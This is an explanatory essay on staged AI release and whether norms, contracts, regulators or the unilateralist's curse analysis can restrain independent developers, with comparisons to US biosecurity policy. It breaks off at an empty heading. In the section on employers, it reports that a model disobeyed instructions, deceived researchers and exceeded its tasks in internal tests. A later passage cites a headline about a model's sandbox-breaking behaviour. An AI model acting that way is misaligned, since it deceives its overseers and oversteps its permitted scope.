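# Can norms of staged AI release bind independent developers?

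## What a staged release norm asks, and of whom

Staged release means making an AI system available in steps, by size, feature or group of users, with time between steps to study the system and prepare for its misuse. It lies between publishing everything at once and withholding a model, method or finding, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. Developers consider staged release and withholding when a capability is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Staged release developed in AI companies and research institutes, but many other people build, modify and publish AI systems with no institution behind them. Whether the same restraint can bind them is a separate and harder question.

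### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The idea is a little older than its best-known case. In 2018, AI researchers shared most of their work, often including the source code. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published that year by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, asked whether they should sometimes withhold a finding, or delay publishing it, for security reasons. The report made no specific proposal, but computer security offered a precedent. Researchers in that field who find a way to attack an important system keep it quiet until the system's developers have had a chance to fix the flaw.

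A year later the AI company OpenAI tried it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text (here 8 million web pages) to predict the next word and can then continue whatever a user types. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's trained parameters are called its weights. OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions, and the code to generate text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing.

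In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit the number of organisations able to do so and give the field time to talk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among language processing researchers as largely negative, and some critics saw the decision as a publicity exercise.

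The rest of GPT-2 came out over nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, gave the timetable:

| 2019 | Parameters | Published in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first tool for detecting the model's text |
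| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template contract for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection model, the updated report |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller models. They are the same models.)

Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and shared the larger versions with outside research groups. It also took other developers' progress into account. In May it judged that many others could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, and counted that in favour of release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI completed the plan anyway so that the field would have one complete test case to look back on.

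OpenAI learned about GPT-2's risks as it released the model in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Releasing the largest version therefore added little risk of deception, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which was not enough to rely on alone. In its final post on the release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

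That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The monitoring covered public forums, where the people who discussed misuse showed little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss states and sophisticated criminal groups. The absence of visible misuse could also mean either that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Their report concluded that staging had mainly affected attackers of low and moderate skill, and that motivated people could replicate a model OpenAI had already described in print.

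OpenAI was more hopeful about the norm itself. "Coordination is difficult, but possible," it wrote in August, and it could point to imitators, all of them organisations with staff and reputations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, held back a large model of its own, as did the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington.

### Norms, rules and what it means to be bound

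OpenAI had no power to make anyone follow its example, but it hoped to encourage a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. The entry sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow such a norm on the condition that they both expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed.

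*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) distinguishes norms from rules by their components. A norm specifies who may, must or must not do what, and under which conditions. A rule adds an "or else", meaning a sanction and somebody whose job is to impose it. For example, "Developers should not publish a model that finds flaws in software until the software's makers have had time to repair them" is a norm. Adding "or the company will dismiss whoever does" makes it a rule.

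OpenAI's research partners for GPT-2 signed a contract. They could not pass the model to third parties, and they had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The agreement ended if they committed a serious breach and failed to remedy it within 30 days of written notice. A stranger who trained a copy at home had signed nothing, so OpenAI could only try to persuade that person.

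Enforcement means that other people detect breaches and penalise them. Employers, courts and funders can do this. Peers can too, by criticising an offender or refusing to work with them, but no particular peer has a duty to, and the strength of the sanction depends on how many people share the norm.

A norm *binds* someone if they comply with it when they would rather not. Compliance alone is weak evidence of this, since some developers never wanted to publish or lacked the hardware to train the model. A better test is a developer who has a finished model, could upload it this evening, wants the credit and thinks the danger is exaggerated. Bicchieri's two conditions suggest why that developer is hard to bind. One condition is expecting others to comply, so anyone who expects a stranger to publish the same thing next month has one less reason to wait.

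Scale is a further difficulty. One hypothesis discussed in the encyclopedia entry is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. How those norms then spread to large populations is a separate problem. The entry also cites evidence that new norms can form quickly among complete strangers, so a norm could still form in a large, scattered population.

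### What a developer can stage

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguished a release's content, timing and distribution (who receives it). GPT-2's public releases varied mainly in content and timing. Staging by distribution is the other common form. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes auditors and expert testers getting a model before the general public does.

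The content can be a finding, a method, code, model weights, or access to a service that runs the model. A finding is a piece of knowledge, such as the existence of a flaw in a widely used program. A method is a description of how to do something, and code is a working implementation of it. Developers can release one of these without the others. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives the case of Google Research, which published a paper on a technique for cloning artistic styles but released no code, because malicious parties might use the resulting images to mislead people.

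Releasing one of these components can make it easier for others to reproduce the rest. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, counted technical papers and training code among the components that make replication easier. A developer who publishes the method but withholds the weights therefore delays access for as long as others need to train their own. OpenAI put itself in roughly this position. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger and colleagues, made the general point that "open" versus "closed" is a false choice, since risks and benefits depend on which components a developer releases.

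Solaiman arranged the options in six levels, in order of increasing openness: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable weights and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. It lists Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models available through an API, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among those with open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change.

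The most important division on that scale is between models offered as a service and models offered for download, and the difference is where the computation happens. When a developer offers a model as a service, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and every request passes through those servers. The developer can therefore log, limit or refuse requests, close an account, or switch the model off. This arrangement is called structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Toby Shevlane and summarizes as the ability to enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access.

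People who download a model's published weights run it on their own machines, so the developer does not receive their requests. Their copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. The download does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers, and Solaiman noted that users of a downloaded model can more easily weaken or disable its safety controls. Developers who favour open weights accept this. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, now assesses its downloads separately from its hosted service and tests them without the service's safeguards, according to Liu Xiaojie's article for the business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

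A staged plan that ends in published weights cannot be reversed, and someone other than the developer may move it forward. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

The contrast has limits, since people can attack or misuse a model through queries alone, and the weights of a very large model are of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. Releasing weights only to approved users is unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, though Solaiman still counted it as a barrier. But a developer who misjudges a service can correct the mistake the next morning, while released weights can't be recalled.

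### Three groups of people and four kinds of work

Each option above is a decision a developer makes about its own system. A norm of staged release therefore depends on each developer separately choosing to follow it, and developers differ greatly in the organizations and resources behind them.

The leading laboratories, at one end of the range, are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. A much larger group of other established institutions consists of foreign firms, start-ups and universities. An established institution here means one with employees, funders, a legal identity and some process for reviewing what it releases. DeepSeek, whose ethics committee must approve the open-weight release of its more capable models, belongs to this group, as does Stability AI. These institutions may reject the leading laboratories' view of what is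 dangerous, but regulators and investors can identify and contact them.

Independent developers are people or loose groups who build, modify or publish AI systems with no employer, funder or regulator reviewing the release. Affiliation is a poor guide to whether a release is reviewed, so a university student who trains and uploads a model on their own initiative counts as independent. Collectives are harder to classify, because some are well organised without employing anyone. Solaiman described EleutherAI, which released several language models with all their components, as a decentralised collective, and BigScience, which built the BLOOM model in the open, as a research community of over 1,000 people with more than 30 working groups.

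People debating release often treat the second and third groups as one. If an American laboratory withholds a model and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the withholding has failed, but no hobbyist has broken a norm, and a measure aimed at hobbyists would not have prevented the failure.

Independent developers also differ in what they do. A few train models from scratch, which takes data, skill and, above all, computing power. Students managed this at GPT-2's scale, but almost no one can afford it at the scale of current leading models. A developer who could would probably have to rent the machines from a company that could refuse.

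Many more independent developers make derivative models by modifying or further training weights that someone else has published. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, but it depends on a supplier. The main obstacle is therefore the supplier deciding not to publish the weights, and the next is websites refusing to host the derivative model.

Other developers build tools around models. Within months of GPT-2's first release, the developer Adam King had put up a website where anyone could try it, and others had written bots for Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues saw the risk in such tools, because an easy interface lets people use a capability they could not have built themselves. A model's owner can cut off a tool that calls its service, but not one that runs on downloaded weights.

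Some publish findings, such as a flaw, a technique or a description of how to obtain some result. Publishing a finding takes a few pages of text and no special hardware, and readers cannot unlearn it. This activity faces the fewest practical obstacles of the four, so whether and when to publish depends almost entirely on the author's judgement.

Independent developers do different kinds of work, so a claim about them in general often holds for only some of these activities. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, may cover someone who trains a large model from scratch but will not cover someone who writes a blog post. A hosting site's rules apply to derivative models posted there but not to a tool that runs on its maker's own server.

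### Five positions and two questions

There are five positions on what, if anything, should hold independent developers to staged release. Advocates of persuasion expect developers to hold back when people they respect expect it and their standing depends on it. Others would act through the businesses that independents rely on, such as model hosts, cloud providers and payment processors, which can refuse to serve them. Supporters of legislation want legal duties and liability for individuals who publish models. A fourth group would leave independents mostly alone and restrain the few suppliers whose weights they build on. A fifth thinks nobody should try to bind independents, because restrictions would sacrifice the benefits of open research and give control of AI to a few wealthy companies and states.

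Part of the disagreement is about values, and much of the rest is about facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya identified the two main factual disputes in 2019, under the heading of beliefs about efficacy. The first is how quickly outsiders reach a capability that a developer has withheld, whether through a rival's release, a copy, a theft or their own rediscovery. The second is whether the delay helps defenders more than attackers. The two answers have to be considered together, because a delay of a few weeks in which defenders repair the exposed systems may help far more than a delay of two years in which they do nothing.

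## How enforcement works inside institutions, and what is missing outside them

Companies and universities can already enforce some restraint about release, mostly through arrangements that exist for other reasons. AI companies put confidentiality terms in employment contracts to protect trade secrets, and universities obey grant conditions because they need the grants. These arrangements also let someone other than the author block a release. The table lists the main ones and what, if anything, replaces them for someone working alone.

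| Lever | How it stops a release inside an institution | What reaches an independent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract and internal review | Staff need approval to publish, and the employer can dismiss or sue anyone who goes ahead without it | Nothing: author and reviewer are the same person |
| Research funding conditions | The funder can withdraw a grant and bar the institution from new ones | Nothing, unless the developer has a grant or hopes for one |
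| Journals and conferences | Editors and ethics reviewers can delay or refuse a paper | Little: the developer can post the work online |
| Customers and investors | A harmful release can cost sales or spoil a share offering | Some, through donations, job prospects and standing among peers |
| Insurance and assets | An insurer can refuse cover, and a court can award damages the company is able to pay | Little, if the developer has no cover and few assets |
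| Regulator | An official can write to the company and order it to stop | Little, if nobody knows who or where the developer is |

### Employers, funders and editors

An employee of a leading laboratory who wants to publish a model against the company's decision has to get past the colleagues who control the servers, and risks being fired and sued. A decision not to release a model therefore holds for nearly all employees, including those who disagree with it.

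OpenAI used this power in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October. Gangwar (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI publicly gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

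This case shows that an internal process can stop a nearly finished product, even at a company in a hurry. It is weaker evidence that such a process would hold back dual-use capabilities, because an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had commercial reasons not to release it. An independent developer might run the same tests just as carefully, but the person reading the results would also be the one who wanted to publish, and nobody else would have to learn what the tests found.

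Funding conditions matter less at the leading AI laboratories than in universities, because the laboratories get their money from investors and customers. The most developed example of such conditions, discussed below, is in biology.

Journals and conferences control prestige more than they control publication. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material especially open to misuse. Some AI conferences send troubling submissions to ethics reviewers. Such screening can influence academics who need publications for their careers. But it comes too late if a model's weights went online months before the paper reached a reviewer, and hobbyists may never submit a paper.

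### Customers, insurers and regulators

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software, are the main example of restricted access in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned the release for February and delayed wider access by four months to build safeguards against misuse, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

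By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but filters block high-risk security tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers the blocked requests. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser limits. Anthropic offers it to organisations that apply through its verification programmes, and to business customers through a separate tool that scans code for flaws.

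OpenAI made a similar division. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that, with no human involved, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from a general goal. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

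Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that it also places at the Critical level, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through its API. Terra has the protections OpenAI built for Astra. The Critical label therefore restricted certain functions and left the company free to sell the rest widely, so a business can afford this form of withholding. However, its effectiveness depends on how well the filters work.

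Both companies had investors to think about. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on Nasdaq, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A disaster traced to one of their models would be expensive at such a moment, but so would falling behind a rival. Investors can therefore push a company towards release as easily as away from it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the restraint came from fear of losing money and how much from the companies' own views about the danger.

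These restrictions apply to independent developers as users of the models, but not to anything they do with weights on their own machines. Someone who builds a tool on Fable is subject to the same filters as everybody else, and Anthropic has invited organisations, rather than individuals, to apply for Mythos.

Insurance and seizable assets also work through the fear of loss. An insurer can exclude a dangerous product from a company's cover or charge more to cover it, and a claimant can expect a large company to pay if a court finds against it. Many independent developers are uninsured and own little, which is also a problem for proposals to make them legally liable.

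Regulators can intervene most directly, provided they know whom to address. In June 2026, US authorities blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns (AFP, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). About two weeks later, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing Anthropic to supply the model to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). These numbered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to the Business Times (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026).

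The order had gaps. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Still, the government stopped most use of a leading model by dealing with one company, because officials knew how to reach that company and it ran the model on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would not have stopped any of the downloaded copies. Officials would have to identify an anonymous uploader before they could even send an order.

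### What holds the laboratory itself

An employment contract obliges an engineer to follow the company's policy, but the company's managers remain free to change it. Only outsiders with some power over the company (regulators, customers, courts, investors) can hold it to a promise it no longer wants to keep.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of danger. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later said that Anthropic had meant to release Mythos that month but was holding it back. Outsiders could rely on neither the company's restraint in this one case nor the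 general promise it had given up.

This is the conditional compliance Bicchieri described, because a company with a stated commitment to safety made its restraint depend on what its rivals did. It would be odd to expect unconditional restraint from an independent developer who has made no such commitment.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms it is a norm, because it lacks an "or else". Publicity might still put some pressure on the companies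 to comply, since an auditor's complaint about a company preparing to sell shares would be news.

Each of those commitments also depends on the signatory being a company. An independent developer has no board to form a committee and no auditor to admit, so the accord could not cover independent developers even if many wanted to sign.

### Dangerous biology and the reach of federal money

Biologists have faced restrictions on research and release for longer than AI developers have, and in the United States those restrictions work mainly through federal grants. The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and could change a pathogen or toxin in any of seven listed ways, such as making it spread more easily.

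Enforcement starts before a project is funded. The lead researcher must declare in writing whether the proposed project meets the definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. A single government review body then examines the projects an agency is considering for funding, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. If work turns out to meet the definition after it has begun, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

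A violator can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, which is a severe penalty for anyone who depends on grants. Agencies may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns institutions of possible liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university with hundreds of grants at stake therefore has good reason to monitor its own scientists, and it can use its employment contracts to do so, so the government doesn't need to monitor every lab itself.

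The policy is weaker for research with less connection to federal funding. An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its research in the field, including privately funded work, and report dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. But the government only "strongly encourages" it to plan how to prevent and stop harm from the privately funded projects. The government also only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow the policy, and warns that ignoring it may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. The policy defines a research institution as a legal entity, which can be as small as a sole proprietorship, so even this encouragement doesn't seem to cover an amateur working at home.

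In a footnote on the policy's first page, the government concedes that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation, and promises that a working group will look at privately funded work. Some existing law applies regardless of who funds the research, notably the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession of listed pathogens and toxins. The July policy leaves that programme in place.

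The ban also mostly exempts purely computational research, the part of biology that most resembles AI development. It covers such research, including the design of new biological agents in software, only if the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology instead.

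The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. In the meantime, a 2025 suspension of federally funded work that might fall under it remains in force. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the policy's reception, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis. In the feature, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research generally. These restrictions fall on scientists whose work was already overseen by an employer, a funder and a biosafety committee.

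Two related proposals would act through federal funding, even though one of them would be a statute. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, proposed new biosafety rules in August 2026 that would cover many more kinds of hazard than the current ones. Like the current rules, they would be a condition of NIH awards and apply to institutions NIH supports, according to a table comparing the two (NIH, 2026). In Congress, a Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The bill would create an independent board to decide which high-risk projects may receive federal funding (The Lobby News, *Risky Research Review Act*).

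Rules on synthetic DNA come closer to reaching amateurs, because almost anyone who wants to build a genetic sequence has to buy either the DNA or a machine that makes it. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening, previously voluntary, a requirement for federally funded researchers. They must buy only from certified suppliers, who check customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The full requirements apply from October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit that also works on biological risks), points out that private laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy elsewhere. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost of screening.

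*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports another gap that Gronvall noticed. The policy covers newly made DNA synthesis machines but not the many already in laboratories, which are subject only to a voluntary trade-in scheme. Model weights that people have already downloaded raise the same difficulty, and unlike machines, they don't wear out.

Closing the gap would mean requiring every seller to screen. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening too so they can keep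 selling to Americans. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed such a law.

Funding conditions would work less well for AI than they do in biology. They work well on people who want the next grant, and biology has many of them because so much of it happens in federally funded universities. The leading AI laboratories and independent developers mostly do without federal research money. The DNA rules are a better model, but they depend on a physical product that researchers must buy again for each project. A developer who already has the weights and a suitable computer doesn't need to go back to a supplier.

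### The unilateralist's curse

Institutions rarely let one enthusiastic person decide on a release, but an independent developer can always release alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses how this lets the most optimistic member of a group decide for everyone. In one of its examples, a research group accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most members think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

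The argument draws on auction theory. When bidders each estimate an item's value with some error, the winner often overpays because the highest estimate wins. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other bidder thinks the winner paid too much. The same problem arises with release when anyone can act alone. The group's average judgement may be excellent, but the person with the highest estimate of the release's value decides, and that estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows.

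In the model, an action has a true value V to the world. Each of n actors sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. If V is really negative, each actor has some probability p of getting it wrong, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Mistaken releases can happen without bad motives or a general bias towards optimism. Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A single actor would then release by mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them does so is about one half.

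Suppose people are much more careful than that, and each has only a 1% chance of releasing something dangerous. With five actors, roughly the number of leading laboratories, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 4.9%. With 1,000 it is 99.996%. Even if a campaign persuaded 900 of the 1,000 to abstain completely, the chance that at least one of the remaining 100 would release something dangerous would still be 63%. To bring the risk back down to 4.9%, the campaign would have to persuade 995 people to abstain, or make each of the 1,000 about two hundred times less likely to release something dangerous.

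Levers such as the employment contract and the review keep staff from releasing models on their own, so a company with several thousand employees counts as one actor, or nearly one. Without those levers, each employee would count as a separate actor.

The numbers depend on three assumptions, and none holds exactly.

Actors aren't independent, because they read the same news and argue in the same forums. If all 1,000 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would stay at 1%. In an intermediate case, suppose that nine times in ten the danger is obvious and each actor releases with probability 0.1%, while one time in ten the danger is easy to miss and the probability is 9.1%. The average is still 1% per actor, but the chance of at least one release among 1,000 falls to 67%, and persuading 900 of them to abstain lowers it further to 19%. Shared judgement therefore makes persuasion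 much more effective than the simple formula implies. But a larger group can also make each actor surer that somebody else will publish, so adding actors may raise p as well as n.

Actors also differ in ability and inclination. Far more people can publish a finding than can train a leading model, so n has to be counted separately for each kind of work. Inclination matters as much. If the 900 people a campaign persuades would never have published, the campaign has achieved nothing, and such people are presumably the easiest to persuade. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, which would leave the able group more enthusiastic than everyone else.

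The last assumption is that one release is enough. This is often true of a finding, or of weights that others copy quickly, but a badly documented model on an obscure site may go unnoticed, and a hosted service can be shut down. The formula also leaves out time, which matters because staged release only requires delay. If each actor has a 1% chance of releasing in any given month, the first release takes about 20 months on average with five actors and less than two months with 100.

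All this assumes that release is harmful. Where it is beneficial, having many independent actors is an advantage, since somebody will go ahead even if most are too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, supports this point by citing Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They had discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have objected. They replied that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also thought that older societies may have been so deferential that more independence did them good, which need not be true of modern science, where the rewards go to whoever is first.

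### Lifting the curse without an enforcer

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who find that any one of them could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to achieve this, some much better suited to independent developers than others.

The actors could pool their information and talk until they agree, but independent developers often can't find each other. Consultation may also defeat its purpose, because explaining a dangerous finding to 999 strangers to ask whether to publish it is nearly the same as publishing it.

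They could instead correct their own judgement, as experienced bidders do. Before acting, each would estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else had looked at it and declined. In the paper's example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a sole actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. The actors don't need to communicate, but each has to guess how many others there are, and the authors doubt that people can do this kind of calculation in practice.

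The third way changes who decides without changing anyone's opinion. The paper shows that even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it doesn't suggest that anyone would adopt it. More realistic options are to defer to existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when a large group of American researchers agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which settled on guidelines. The biologists belonged to a profession whose members could meet in one place, but few independent AI developers belong to anything comparable.

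One proposal for people who can't meet is to imagine a vote, and to go ahead only if they judge that most of those able to do the same thing would approve. A developer working alone could follow this rule immediately. But no sanction backs it, so it would bind only people who already care about the common good, and they would need to know how their judgment compares with everyone else's. The developers most likely to release something harmful are the most optimistic ones, and the rule restrains them only if they realise they are unusually optimistic.

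## The case for persuasion and professional standing

The principle of conformity restrains only people who already care about the common good. Advocates of persuasion reply that the number of such people can grow. Developers can teach each other to think about misuse before publishing, give credit to those who hold back and think less of those who don't. None of this requires knowing a developer's address or having legal power over them. This matters most for findings, because little else prevents their publication.

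Independent developers are also more open to such pressure than their lack of an employer suggests. Many publish under their own names because they want recognition, and some hope to work alongside the people who would judge them. The pressure would not affect anonymous developers who want neither, but laws would also be hard to enforce against them.

Persuasion can also delay a release even if it doesn't convince everyone. In the earlier example of 100 developers who each have a 1% chance of publishing in any month, persuading 80 of them not to publish would raise the average wait for the first release from less than two months to about five and a half.

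### What its advocates propose

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to establish a norm by example and argument. Within eight months of the GPT-2 announcement, she could name several organisations that had followed OpenAI's lead, including the start-up AI21 Labs, which released a text generator only at a size that others had already made public. She also named one independent developer, Connor Leahy.

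Crootof, a law professor, expected only limited compliance, as with any norm. She pointed out that some researchers ignore even the strong norm of openness in machine learning. She also took seriously the suspicion that companies exaggerate dangers to keep valuable work to themselves. She proposed that developers who withhold work publish their reasons, so that others can challenge the bad ones and refine the norm. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for the same purpose, so that a laboratory could not simply cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy. Independent developers have little reason to follow a norm they see as a cover for trade secrets.

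The most detailed recommendations came from *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published by the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. It made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should state in every paper what it contributes, its possible consequences and how much computation it used, and should make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review consequences early in a project and commend people who identify dangers. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel of experts, which might suggest cutting passages, staging the release or giving the code only to vetted people.

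The panel is separate because authors would stop admitting dangers if doing so could get a paper rejected. The consortium wanted reviewers to reward frankness and leave the decision about publication to someone else.

Only the two recommendations for individuals apply directly to a developer who has no research leader and submits nothing to journals. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that some AI research bypasses peer review, and asked researchers who bypass it to provide the extra information voluntarily. Even reporting computation can help imitators. The Partnership wanted the figure partly because it helps analysts estimate who else could train a similar model, and a would-be imitator can make the same estimate.

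Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a standing board to review outside researchers' requests for access to models. A developer would announce that a model was available for research, and researchers would apply with a short account of their purpose, the access they needed and the risks. The board, drawn from universities, companies and civil society, would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring each request. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see when it departed from the board's advice. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of such decisions, much as courts build up case law.

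The proposed board would judge people who want access to somebody else's model, so an independent developer would normally deal with it as an applicant. Such a board could also advise independents who have built something worrying and don't want to decide alone, though nobody seems to have set one up.

### When a group can police itself

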